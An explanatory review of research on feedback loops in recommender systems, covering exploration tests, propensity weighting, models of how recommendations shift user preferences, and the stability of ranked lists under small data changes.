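Exploration means showing items in order to learn about them. Operators usually test a change by giving two random groups of users different versions of the system. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that such tests tend to show that exploration has no effect on engagement or reduces it. These tests understate the benefit of exploration because only the exploring group gets the weaker recommendations, while both groups get the good items it discovers. Su and colleagues, who work at Google, designed tests to separate these effects on a short-video platform with billions of users.

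In one test, researchers gave each of two groups 5% of the users and a separate 5% of the videos, so one group's discoveries could not affect the other. One group's system reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. A video became ineligible for these places once it had a set number of positive responses, and the researchers counted only the responses it received after that. In this group, 119% more videos gained over 100 such responses within a week than in the other group. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the higher thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million responses. The gap widened over time, partly because creators in the exploring group produced more videos that found an audience.

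Having more successful videos does not necessarily make viewers happier, so Su and colleagues also hid a random part of the catalogue from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop was larger over time and when more of the catalogue was hidden. This is indirect evidence that exploration benefits users, because hiding videos at random also removes established favourites. Su and colleagues add that the benefit of a larger catalogue may level off.

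Another of their tests is more relevant to retraining. They trained one model on data collected with exploration and another on data collected from a different group without it, then served both models without exploration. Users of the model trained on exploratory data were more satisfied, and the difference was still growing after three months. The benefit must have come from the data, because the two systems were otherwise the same. The comparison doesn't include how much exploration worsened recommendations for the users who supplied that data.

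The system in that test explored by Thompson sampling rather than uniformly at random. It replaced each video's predicted score with a random draw from a range of plausible scores. The range is wide when the model is uncertain, so an unfamiliar video sometimes gets a high draw and reaches the top, while one that the model confidently rates as poor rarely does. In a six-week test of a version that needed less computation, users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. The benefits of targeted exploration thus seem to have made up for its losses within weeks. Su and colleagues point out that users of this service like new videos, so the result may not carry over to a shop or a library.

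Splitting the catalogue between groups can itself affect the results. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a two-month test in which every group had the same recommender but a different share of the platform's creators. Users in groups with fewer creators engaged less with new and little-seen posts, and the number who viewed a post to the end fell most. Google's two groups had equally small catalogues, so the comparison is fair, but the gains could be larger or smaller with the full catalogue.

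Exploration does not always lower clicks, even in the short term. *DEGR* (2026) describes a system that reorders recommendations on the homepage of the Chinese retailer JD. In seven-day tests it raised the click-through rate by 1.22% with a rule that encourages varied exploration, and by 0.72% without the rule. A week is too short to show what the extra variety does to later models.

### Recommendations withheld at random

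An operator can also learn by randomly withholding recommendations, without showing anyone an unsuitable item. Spotify already did this for a small share of recommendations in its routine experiments. Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, used the resulting data to predict whether a listener would play an item without a recommendation. A system trained only on the recommendations it made treats plays that would have happened anyway as results of its recommendations.

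For each listener and item, their model predicts the probability of a play if Spotify recommends the item and the probability if it does not. The difference would normally measure the recommendation's effect, but Spotify counts these plays over different periods. It credits a recommendation only with plays in the next minutes or hours, while it allows two days for listeners to find the item unaided. The researchers therefore recommended an item only if the first probability was above one threshold and the second was below another, rather than subtracting one from the other.

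In a two-week test with millions of users, the second threshold cut the number of recommendations shown by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37% (95% confidence interval −0.86% to +0.21%). Vlontzos and colleagues infer that about 93% of the original recommendations led listeners to things they would not have found themselves. The test does not establish this, because a stricter threshold would have removed more recommendations. The test shows that Spotify could drop some recommendations with little or no loss of listening, which frees places for items that need the exposure.

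### Weighting by the chance of exposure

The other remedy corrects skewed data by giving more weight to the responses the system was least likely to collect. Inverse propensity weighting gives each response a weight of 1 divided by its propensity, the probability that the system would show that item to that user.

Suppose a music service has 100 folk fans and 100 metal fans. It shows a new song to 80% of the folk fans, of whom 60% like it, and to 20% of the metal fans, of whom 10% like it.

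| Listeners | Saw the song | Liked it | Weight | Weighted number who saw it | Weighted likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk fans | 80 | 48 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 | 60 |
| Metal fans | 20 | 2 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 100 | 10 |

In the raw data, 50 of the 100 people who saw the song liked it, or 50%. After weighting, the figure is 70 out of 200, or 35%, which is the share that would like the song if everyone saw it. The weights work because the 20 metal fans who saw the song represent all 100 metal fans.

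The result depends heavily on those 20 people. One more like from a metal fan would raise the estimate by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for one more from a folk fan. If the service never showed the song to metal fans, their weight would be 1 / 0 and the method would fail. No other weight would help, because the data would contain nothing about metal fans' opinions. The method therefore requires every propensity to be above zero, which statisticians call the positivity condition.

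Random exposure satisfies this condition, so the two remedies work well together, but small propensities still make the estimate vary widely from one sample to the next. If epsilon is 0.1 and the system draws its random item from 1,000, an item that is not the top prediction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, and a single click on it counts as 10,000 clicks.

The same reasoning applies to position. If only half of users look at a given position in the list, each click there counts twice. RAICR, the correction for lists of two answers, also gives more credit for votes won from a worse position.

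### Causal adjustment of retraining

In a feedback loop, the propensities change every time the system retrains, but Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) point out in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* that the operator can still calculate them. Past clicks affect the next recommendation only through the fitted model, and the operator has that model and knows the rule that turns its predictions into recommendations. Weighting each response by the inverse of the probability that the system would recommend that item at the time removes the loop's effect on average, if positivity holds.

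Positivity often fails because many services never recommend the same item twice to the same user. Krauth and colleagues' method, called CAFL (causal adjustment for feedback loops), fills these gaps with the user's response from a time when the item could appear. In the simplest case the system recommends one pair of user and item per step, and the weight of a response is

W = N / (N − s) × [t − s + (N − t) / (N − s + 1) × 1/p],

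where N is the number of possible pairs, s is the step at which the system recommended this pair, t is the current step and p is the pair's probability at step s. The term t − s makes up for the later steps, at which the pair could not appear again.

After four steps with ten pairs, the response from the first step has a weight of 10 if the system chose that pair purely at random (p = 0.1), 4.7 if the model gave it a high probability (p = 0.5), and 37 if the model gave it a low one (p = 0.02). By the tenth step, every earlier response has a weight of 10 regardless of its probability, because the system has seen all the pairs and no correction is needed.

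Krauth and colleagues prove that the correction is right on average under three assumptions:

- Recommending an item to one user does not affect other users' ratings or that user's ratings of other items at the same step.
- A user's response to an item does not depend on when the system recommends it.
- Every pair of user and item has some chance of appearing in at least one step.

Visible download counts like those in Music Lab can violate the first assumption, because one person's choice influences the next person's. Changing tastes violate the second, although the researchers describe an extension that models the change. A system that always shows its top predictions violates the third, because an item that never reaches the top has no chance of being shown. It would have to add some randomness before it could use the correction.

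In simulations, CAFL predicted users' ratings and ranked items more accurately than ordinary retraining. In most cases, however, it did less well than a model trained on responses to randomly chosen items, so better data beat reweighting. A separate test compared CAFL with earlier corrections on 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items:

| Correction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| Less weight for popular items | 1.99 |
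| Poisson factorisation, a different prediction model | 1.95 |
| An earlier propensity method by Pan and colleagues | 1.90 |
| CAFL | 1.82 |

CAFL reduced the error by about 9%, but the test favored weighting because it gave most items far more exposure than a real top-ten list does. Items in a user's top 100 were only ten times as likely to appear as the other 900, so at the start nearly half of all recommendations came from outside the top 100.

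Krauth and colleagues also measured how much different users' recommendations overlapped. In a simulation based on film ratings, the feedback loop increased the overlap and CAFL reduced it. In their version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the model trained on random data gave users more similar recommendations than the one trained in the loop, and CAFL also increased the similarity. Similar recommendations are therefore not always caused by the loop, and removing its effect need not make them more varied. They averaged these measures over ten runs, so the results do not show whether the same items became popular each time.

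### Ratings without a record of exposure

Inverse weighting requires a record of what the system was likely to show, and published sets of ratings rarely include one. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to recover users' original preferences from a single snapshot of ratings. They treat the observed grid of ratings as the sum of true ratings and ratings that the recommender caused. Many combinations would give the same sum, so they need strong assumptions to tell the two apart:

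1. The recommender suggests items similar to those a user has already rated, and the user's agreement adds new ratings.
2. An average probability of accepting a recommendation can stand in for individual decisions, which nobody recorded.
3. The recommender leaves each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, roughly unchanged.
4. The recommender's influence shrinks by a constant factor α with each further round.
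5. The total influence stays small enough for the sum over all rounds to be finite.

The method splits the grid into patterns, such as a tendency for people who like one action film to like others. Each pattern has a strength σ, which the loop inflates according to

σ(observed) = σ(true) / (1 − α × σ(true)²).

Solving for the true strength gives

σ(true) = −1 / (2 × α × σ(observed)) + √(1 / (4 × α² × σ(observed)²) + 1/α).

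With α = 1, the value used for all the real data, the method reduces an observed strength of 0.5 to 0.41 and a strength of 10 to 0.95. It therefore attributes most of any very strong pattern to the recommender. A strong pattern could also be a taste that many people really share, and a single snapshot is not enough to tell which.

Sinha and colleagues compared the observed and corrected ratings and calculated the share of ratings that the recommender seemed to have affected:

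| Data | Known source of feedback | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Jester, two sets of joke ratings | None | 4% and 5% |
| Music Lab, first experiment | Download counts | 11% |
| Music Lab, second experiment | Download counts and a sorted list | 15% |
| Netflix | Personalised recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens, three sets of film ratings | Personalised recommender | 28%, 30% and 38% |

The order is plausible, with the lowest figures for the joke ratings and the highest for the two film services. Sinha and colleagues describe one Music Lab set as having no download counts and the other as having them, but the numbers of participants match the first and second experiments, both of which showed counts to most people. The difference between the two sets probably reflects the sorted list.

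The method may also count shared tastes as the effect of a recommender. Reviews of beer and wine scored between 15% and 22%, compared with 12% for food. Sinha and colleagues suggest that common features, such as the age of a wine, guide many reviewers' ratings. They also read Netflix's lower score as a sign that its recommender matched users' tastes better than MovieLens's did, but it could equally mean that fewer users followed the recommendations. They left open how a recommender would behave if it retrained on the corrected ratings.

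### Position correction at Zalando

In a live test at Zalando, reported in 2024, Dzhoha and colleagues corrected for position by giving their model each item's position as an input during training. The model assumes that the effects of position and relevance on the score add up. They avoided inverse weights because these are hard to estimate accurately and can make results erratic.

The average popularity of the top six items fell by 5.7%, compared with 2.9% across the top 84. Purchases and other interactions also spread over more of the catalogue, as the share of items that made up the top tenth of interactions rose by 3.1%. Zalando's financial measures did not change significantly.

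Before the live test, Dzhoha and colleagues used past data to try stronger versions, which let the model attribute more clicks to position. The strongest lowered the popularity of the top six items by 14.7%, but ranking accuracy fell by 2.7% even after an adjustment for position bias. The version they chose lowered popularity by 4.3% with no significant loss of accuracy. A completely random order would have lowered popularity by 48% but missed half the relevant items that the old model placed in the top six. That loss is probably an overestimate, since customers could only click on what the old ranking had shown them, but it suggests why operators randomize only a small share of the list.

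## Recommendations that change what users want, 2018 to 2026

Random exposure, causal correction and most simulations of retraining assume that users' tastes are fixed. If recommendations change those tastes, even unbiased data show only what users like after the recommendations they have had so far. Other recommendations might have led to other tastes, and equally unbiased data would then support a different ranking. Models of this process concern the stability of preferences, though some also show whether the same user could end up with different tastes in different runs.

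### One reader and a news recommender

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled a single reader of a news service. They released the first version in 2018. The reader's opinion on an issue is a number from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), and each article has a position of either −1 or 1. After each recommendation,

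new opinion = α × initial opinion + β × current opinion + γ × article's position,

where α, β and γ add up to 1. They set how strongly the reader holds on to the initial opinion, to the current one, and to the message of the latest article. The headline alone has this effect, even if the reader doesn't click. The chance of a click is

½ + ½ × opinion × article's position,

so readers prefer articles that agree with them. The recommender is epsilon-greedy, and shows the side with the lower click rate so far with probability ε.

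In simulations, the recommender nearly always ended up favouring one side. The reader's average opinion then settles at

[α × initial opinion ± γ × (1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ),

with a plus if the recommender favours articles in favour and a minus if it favours articles against. Both outcomes are possible if the initial opinion is closer to zero than (γ/α) × (1 − 2ε), which means that the articles can outweigh the reader's prejudice. Otherwise the recommender ends up on the reader's original side. With α = 0.2, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.1, the formulas give these results for a reader who starts at 0.3:

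| ε | Average opinion in the long run | Share of articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 or −0.10 | 72.5% or 54.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 59% |
| 0.5 (random articles) | 0.20 | 50% |

A reader with an opinion of 0.50 clicks on 75% of the articles in favour and 25% of those against. At −0.10, the reader clicks on 45% and 55%. Both sets of click rates are accurate, but they support opposite rankings. The recommender can also get stuck with the less profitable outcome, because the reader's opinion has moved towards the articles it showed.

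More randomness here makes the outcome more predictable and shifts the reader's opinion less, but it reduces clicks. Rossi and colleagues proved that the relation between extra clicks and the shift in opinion depends only on the reader, so no choice of ε avoids the trade-off. For a reader who starts out neutral, halving the shift also removes three quarters of the extra clicks.

### Degenerate loops

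The pull of the initial opinion limits how far this reader can drift. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied users without such a limit. They represent a user's interest in each item as a number that can rise or fall indefinitely, and μ(t) is the list of these numbers at step t. The loop is weakly degenerate if the distance between μ(t) and μ(0) eventually exceeds any bound, even if it sometimes falls back. It is strongly degenerate if the distance goes to infinity, so that it eventually stays above any bound.

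If the system never stops showing an item, weak degeneracy essentially requires a threshold level of interest. Interest above the threshold always has some chance of rising, and interest below it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, each change in interest is limited in size and the average change makes extreme interest more extreme by at least a fixed amount.

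Weak degeneracy is very easy to meet. An interest that moves up or down one step with each coin toss satisfies it, although nothing reinforces that interest. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people usually mean by an echo chamber, because strong likes and dislikes then reinforce themselves.

Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders in a simulation with 100 items, five of which the user saw at each step. A click changed the user's interest in an item by an amount δ, and the lack of a click changed it by −δ. Each item had its own δ, which was negative for some items, so that clicking reduced interest. From fastest to slowest, the recommenders changed the user's interests in this order:

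1. The "optimal oracle" knew every δ and showed the items with the highest values.
2. The "oracle" knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five strongest.
3. Thompson sampling, the method in Google's tests, learned from the user's clicks.
4. The upper confidence bound method added a bonus for items it had rarely shown, and began with those it had never shown.
5. The random recommender ignored the user's interests.

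Perfect knowledge of current tastes therefore led to faster drift than learning from clicks did. Drift was slowest under random exposure, but the user still changed. When the researchers added a little noise to the oracle's scores, drift sped up, because the oracle happened to select items with a higher δ. Larger amounts of noise slowed it down again.

Their main remedy is to keep adding items to the catalogue, so that the system can limit how often it shows any one of them. Random recommendation and the upper confidence bound method stopped the drift even when the catalogue grew more slowly than linearly with time. Thompson sampling needed linear growth, and the two oracles drifted regardless. The remedy is less promising if interest attaches to a topic instead of a single item, because a service can add new videos about the same conspiracy theory every day but can't add new topics at that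 rate.

### Preference amplification

Jiang and colleagues treated items as independent, so a click on one war film revealed nothing about another. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied drift under matrix factorisation, which learns from similar items. Call the user's list of numbers u, the item's list x and the resulting score s. The system predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and it recommends items with higher scores more often. The user's actual probability of liking the item is

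σ(s) + γ × a(s) × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²).

γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user changes. The factor a(s) equals 1 − σ(s) when the score s is zero or more and σ(s) when it is negative, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The user likes items with positive scores slightly more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores slightly less. The difference is largest for moderate scores, because people with firm opinions can change less.

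The system then corrects its picture of the user:

new u = u + η × average of [(actual − predicted probability) × x],

where η is the learning rate and the average runs over the items that it recommends. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an item has a score of 0.5. The system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like it, but the actual chance is 79%. If the system raises its prediction to 79%, the actual chance rises to 85%.

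A fixed point is a value of u that the correction leaves unchanged. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that if the items differ in as many independent ways as u has numbers, the only fixed point is u = 0, where the user has a 50% chance of liking any item. It is unstable because u gets longer at every step from any other starting value, which tends to make the scores more extreme. The system therefore has no stable fixed point. This is related to stability under retraining, except that the user changes along with the model.

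The result depends on the assumption that the user's interest always exceeds the system's prediction. If the interest stopped rising at some level, the prediction could reach that level and the drift could end. The proof also gives no rate of growth.

In simulations, Kalimeris and colleagues gave users an initial leaning towards a small class of problematic items in a catalogue of 100,000. Even when this class made up 0.1% of the catalogue, the chance that the system would recommend such an item kept rising. Ordinary items that suited the user's tastes served as a bridge to the problematic ones. A lower learning rate kept the recommendations more varied, because the system reacted less to each response.

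### A recommender that assumes fixed tastes

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a recommender that assumes fixed tastes while its own recommendations change them. The user's tastes, ψ, move towards each recommended item w, whether or not the user likes it:

new ψ = ψ + b × (w − ψ).

The sensitivity b shrinks over time, since people's early experiences tend to affect them most. The recommender estimates the user's tastes from all past ratings, then picks each item with a probability proportional to e^(a × predicted rating). Raising a makes it exploit its estimate more and explore less.

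Lankireddy and colleagues replaced this random process with differential equations for its average long-run behaviour. At an equilibrium of these equations, the recommender's estimate equals the user's actual tastes, and those tastes equal the average of the items it recommends. The recommender can therefore estimate the user's tastes exactly even though it wrongly assumes that they never changed.

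With two opposite items, at 1 and −1, the balance condition becomes ψ = tanh(a × ψ), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If a is below 1, the only solution is ψ = 0, so the user ends up indifferent. If a is 2, the user ends up at about 0.96 or −0.96. This agrees with the researchers' general finding that recommenders that exploit more can polarise users.

Exploring more does not preserve tastes in this model either. When a is below 1, a user who starts at 0.8 also ends up at 0, because varied recommendations slowly erase the original preference and nothing pulls the user back to it.

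### A mix of content that leaves tastes alone

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, designed a recommender that aims to keep users' tastes where they began. They represent the user's tastes p and each item q as arrows of length 1, so that only direction matters. The user's liking for an item, p · q, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each recommendation,

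new p = p + η × (p · q) × q, rescaled to length 1.

The user moves towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and moves further when the feeling is stronger.

The system can easily get high ratings from such a user by picking any item the user likes at all and showing it repeatedly until the user loves it. Dean and Morgenstern measure performance by regret, the shortfall from a perfect score of 1, summed over all steps. This crude method's regret on ratings stays below a constant however long it runs. But everyone who sees the same item ends up with the same tastes, a local loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

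They therefore score the system by p · p₀, the similarity between the user's current and initial tastes. Always showing the item closest to the user's initial tastes does badly on this measure unless the match is exact. Suppose the nearest items lie 30 degrees to either side of the user. If the system shows only one of them, the user's tastes drift until they match it. Similarity falls to cos 30°, or 0.87, and the system loses 0.13 at every step from then on. If it instead picks between the two with equal probability at each step, their pulls cancel out on average and the user's tastes stay near where they started.

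This works only if the catalogue is rich enough, which involves two requirements:

- The system must be able to build the user's initial tastes by adding up items with positive weights. It can count an item the user dislikes as its opposite, because the user moves away from it.
- The mix must pull more strongly along the initial tastes than in any other direction, so that chance movements to the side die out.

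Two items placed 60 degrees to either side of the starting point would meet the first requirement but fail the second. Their pulls would balance at the starting point, but any small movement to one side would grow. The limit for two items placed symmetrically is 45 degrees. For larger catalogues, a computer can efficiently check whether a suitable mix exists and find the weights.

Under further conditions, Dean and Morgenstern proved that with high probability the regret after T steps is at most

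4e² × (s + 2) × [1 + log((T + s)/s)] + T × ‖v − p₀‖,

where v is the direction in which the mix pulls most strongly and s sets how slowly the user's sensitivity fades. If v matches the initial tastes, the last term disappears and regret grows only logarithmically, so the average loss per step goes to zero. The bound describes this trend better than it describes actual losses. Even if s were only 100, it would allow the maximum loss of 1 per step for about the first 19,000 recommendations.

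The proof requires the user to become less sensitive to recommendations over time. If sensitivity stays constant, every recommendation keeps shifting the user's tastes, which can stay near where they started but never settle. The system must also know the user's initial tastes, but asking for ratings changes them. Dean and Morgenstern showed that exact ratings of sufficiently varied items can in principle reveal the initial tastes, but left noisy ratings to future work.

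### Users who limit their own consumption

Users can also protect their opinions without the operator's help. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, adapted the model of the news reader so that only articles the user clicks on have an effect. After a click, the opinion changes as before. Without one, it becomes

[α × initial opinion + β × current opinion] / (α + β),

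which brings it back towards its starting point.

They compared three clicking rules for a user who keeps receiving the same recommendation. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.2, a user whose opinion starts at −1 and who always clicks on content at 1 ends up at 0.375, on the other side of zero. A user who gradually stops clicking returns to −1. Under the adaptive rule, the user clicks less only while their opinion is more than a chosen distance from its starting point. This keeps the long-run drift, measured at the end of each period of clicking and abstaining, within that distance.

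The user's utility is λ times the average enjoyment from clicks, minus (1 − λ) times the final change in opinion. If every click is worth 1, always clicking beats quitting in this example only when λ is above 0.58. In a simulation that weighted enjoyment and opinion change equally, the adaptive rule gave the user the highest utility and always clicking gave the lowest. The platform earned the most when the user always clicked.

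These benefits depend on the assumption that ignoring an article cancels its influence. In the model by Rossi and colleagues, the headline changes the reader's opinion before the reader decides whether to click. A real recommender would also probably respond to a lack of clicks by showing something else, which the theory does not cover.

Friends make it harder for users to opt out. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) added a social network and let users click with some probability. A reactive user divides this probability by a fixed factor whenever their opinion has drifted past a limit, and the probability never goes back up. The researchers proved that, for a user who influences no one else, it falls to zero if constant clicking would push the user past the limit.

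Even then, the recommender influences the user through friends who keep clicking. If everyone starts at −1, with the same α and β as before, the friends end up at 0.375, and a user who has stopped clicking but listens to them ends up at about −0.39.

### Whether tastes should stay fixed

Dean and Morgenstern defend preserving initial tastes as a way to avoid manipulating users. In their model, a recommender that maximises ratings needs to learn very little about users, because it can change their tastes to suit its catalogue. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that the recommender has served the tastes a user had when they signed up.

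But their measure counts every change as a loss, even changes that users welcome. Lankireddy and colleagues contrast someone who discovers a new favourite album through a recommendation with a platform that promotes hateful posts because they get more engagement. They cite work by Franklin and colleagues (2022) on which kinds of preference change are permissible, and a proposal by Carroll and colleagues (2022) for recommenders that predict their own effect on users and avoid only undesirable shifts. Someone must then decide which shifts are undesirable, which a rule against all change does not require.

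Researchers also disagree about the starting point for measuring change. Dean and Morgenstern use the user's initial tastes, but these may have come from earlier recommendations, advertising or friends. Rossi and colleagues instead compare the reader's opinion with what it would have been after random articles. The reader who went from 0.3 to 0.5 moved by 0.2 on the first measure and by 0.3 on the second. Random articles are not a neutral standard either, because their effect depends on what the catalogue contains.

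In the work on reactive users, each user decides how much drift to accept. This respects differences between people, but any change of mind still lowers utility in the formula, even when the user has learned something. Preserving initial tastes is easier to defend for political news than for music, where many people use a recommender to find music they don't yet know they like.

### Evidence from real users

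The evidence for these models comes mostly from mathematics and simulation. Jiang and colleagues tested their model on the MovieLens film ratings, in which earlier researchers had found that both the films recommended to users and the films they watched became less varied over time. The results were inconclusive because they depended on which proxy was used for users' interest.

Kalimeris and colleagues ran a live test on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users who had been shown an average of more than 25% borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed, among their videos over a week. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and they changed nothing for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions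 rose by up to 2%.

The test shows that a platform can reduce such exposure without losing engagement, at least for three weeks. It measured only what people saw and how they responded, so it does not show that the recommender had changed anyone's tastes or that the intervention changed them back. A direct test would have to measure tastes outside the feed, before and after people use different recommenders.

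## How much one interaction can change a ranked list, 2010 to 2026

A user's recommendations can change even if the user does nothing, because the system retrains on all users' data. Researchers first tested how much small changes in the data affect predicted ratings, and later how much they affect the ranked lists.

### New ratings that agree with the predictions

In 2010, Gediminas Adomavicius and Jingjing Zhang defined a recommendation algorithm as stable if new ratings that agree with its predictions leave its other predictions unchanged. Suppose a film service predicts that a viewer would give one film four stars and another three. If the viewer watches the first film and gives it four stars, most people would expect the service to still predict three stars for the second film after retraining, because the new rating only confirms an earlier prediction.

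In *Iterative Smoothing Technique for Improving Stability of Recommender Systems* (2012), they measure this in four steps:

1. Train the algorithm on the known ratings and predict all the missing ones.
2. Pick some of these predictions at random and add them to the data, as if users had really given those ratings.
3. Retrain the algorithm and predict the remaining missing ratings again.
4. Compare the two sets of predictions.

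The measure is the root mean squared shift,

RMSS = √[Σ (P₁ − P₂)² / N],

where P₁ and P₂ are the predictions for the same user and film before and after retraining, and the sum runs over all N pairs of user and film that have both. A perfectly stable algorithm scores 0.

The table gives their results for a sample of 3,000 Netflix users and 3,000 films. Error is the root mean squared difference between predicted and real ratings, in stars. Smoothing is the remedy they proposed.

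| Basis of the prediction | Error | Shift | Error with smoothing | Shift with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.937 | 0.121 | 0.936 | 0.114 |
| Average ratings of the user and the film | 0.962 | 0.147 | 0.956 | 0.135 |
| Ratings of similar films | 0.958 | 0.439 | 0.938 | 0.229 |
| Ratings by similar users | 0.961 | 0.461 | 0.941 | 0.246 |

Without smoothing, the four methods are almost equally accurate, but the least stable method's predictions shift nearly four times as much as the most stable method's. A typical shift of 0.46 stars is large on a one-to-five scale, especially when the new data contain no surprises. *Stability of Recommendation Algorithms* (2012) extended the comparison to six algorithms and four datasets. Methods that fit a single model to all the ratings were consistently more stable than those that look up similar users or items.

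The way these methods work suggests why. The method in the last row predicts a rating from the 20 most similar users who have rated the same film. New ratings change who counts as similar and who has rated the film, so other users replace some of the 20. Matrix factorisation behaves more like a straight line fitted to points on a graph, which hardly moves if a new point falls on it.

An algorithm can be highly stable without being useful. A system could predict every missing rating as the average of the user's known ratings. If someone has given three films 3, 4 and 5 stars, it predicts 4 for every other film, and adding a fourth rating of 4 leaves the average at 4. This rule is perfectly stable, but it can't rank the films because it gives them all the same score.

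Smoothing makes an algorithm's predictions more consistent with one another:

1. The algorithm trains on the real ratings and predicts the missing ones.
2. It trains again on the real ratings and the predictions together, and produces a new prediction for every missing rating.
3. It repeats the second step for a set number of rounds, or until the predictions stop changing.

The original design trained a separate model for each missing rating, so that no prediction could influence its own replacement. A small set of film ratings with 943 users and 1,682 films would have needed about 1.5 million models per round, so Adomavicius and Zhang tested a version with one model per round. Across three datasets, smoothing reduced the shift by an average of 55% for the two methods that use similar users or films, and by 14% for the other two. It also reduced prediction error by an average of 1.4%.

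Some of the gain in stability comes from the design of the test. Smoothing trains the algorithm on its own predictions, and the test then adds more of them. The result is therefore little evidence of how the algorithm would respond to a rating that differs from its predictions.

*Improving Stability of Recommender Systems* (2014) compared smoothing with bagging, which trains copies of an algorithm on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. Both made predictions substantially more stable without reducing their accuracy.

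The size of a shift in predicted ratings doesn't determine whether the ranking changes. If every prediction rises by half a star, the order stays the same, but a shift of 0.02 stars in one prediction can swap two films predicted at 4.01 and 4.00. *Classification, Ranking, and Top-K Stability of Recommendation Algorithms*, published in 2016, therefore added versions of the measure for the order of items and for the few items at the top.

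### Rank list sensitivity

The 2022 study by Oh and colleagues asked how far lists move when a single interaction changes, whether or not the change agrees with the model's predictions. They tested sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of that user's earlier ones. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a model on the first 90% of each user's interactions.
2. For each interaction in the last 10%, record the model's ranking of all the items.
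3. Delete, replace or insert one interaction in the training data.
4. Train a second model from the same starting point and record its rankings.
5. Compare the two rankings for each test interaction, and average the results.

They call the average rank list sensitivity:

RLS = (1/n) × Σ sim(R(k), R′(k)),

where R(k) and R′(k) are the two rankings for test interaction k, n is the number of test interactions, and sim is either rank-biased overlap or the Jaccard similarity of the top ten. Despite the name, a high value means that the lists hardly changed.

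The data came from songs played on Last.fm, places visited by users of the location app Foursquare, edits to Wikipedia pages and posts on Reddit. Each dataset had between 134,000 and 1.3 million interactions from 980 to 4,675 users. The four models were all neural networks:

- LSTM reads a user's history one item at a time.
- TiSASRec weighs earlier items by their place in the history and the time between them.
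- JODIE updates its description of both the user and the item after each interaction.
- LatentCross, which YouTube has used, takes account of context such as the time since the last interaction.

On the Foursquare data, deleting one random interaction reduced the average rank-biased overlap from 1 to between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the model. Oh and colleagues put the overlap of two random lists at about 0.5, so 0.78 is only slightly above the midpoint between random and identical lists. Because the deleted interaction belonged to one of 2,106 users, nearly all of the drop came from people whose own histories had not changed.

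Deleting one interaction barely changed the usual accuracy scores. In a comparison of models trained with and without that interaction, the share of tests in which the user's actual next item reached the top ten changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. An operator who checked only accuracy before replacing a model would not notice that the two versions show users different lists.

Whether this does harm depends on what the system recommends. Oh and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests medical treatments. They argue that if an error in one patient's record can change the suggestion for another, perhaps nobody should follow the system's suggestions. For songs, the change may only replace one good suggestion with another.

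### The choice of interaction

Random deletion shows the effect of ordinary errors, but early interactions have more influence than later ones. With LatentCross on the Foursquare data, deleting a random user's first interaction reduced the overlap to 0.86 on average, while deleting a random user's last interaction reduced it to 0.96. This is because these models train on the data in chronological order, so an early change affects all the training that follows.

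Oh and colleagues used this pattern to design CASPER ("Cascade-based Perturbation"), which looks for the interaction that would disturb the lists most if altered. It draws an arrow from each interaction to the same user's next interaction, and another to the next interaction anyone has with the same item. It then counts the interactions that can be reached from each one by following the arrows, and alters the interaction with the highest count.

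Suppose Anna plays song A and then song B, and Ben later plays song A and then song C. CASPER draws arrows from Anna's first play to her second play and to Ben's play of song A, and from there to his play of song C. It would alter Anna's first play because the arrows lead from it to all three later plays, more than from any other play. To find that play, CASPER needs the training data and the length of history that the model uses, but not the model's parameters.

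The table shows the average overlap on the Foursquare data after a change to one interaction.

| Model | Random deletion | Deletion chosen by CASPER | Replacement with the least popular item, chosen by CASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| TiSASRec | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| JODIE | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| LatentCross | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

LatentCross was the most stable model under random deletion but the least stable under CASPER's deletion, so an average over random changes can hide a serious weakness. Replacing the original item with the least popular one made JODIE and LatentCross produce lists that overlapped with their earlier lists little more than random lists would. CASPER had less effect on LSTM and TiSASRec, which read only each user's latest 50 interactions and so shorten the chains of interactions through which a change spreads.

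Fake clicks added today come last in the training order, where they do the least damage, so an attacker could not easily use them to disrupt a service. CASPER may miss the most harmful interaction in a system that does not train in chronological order.

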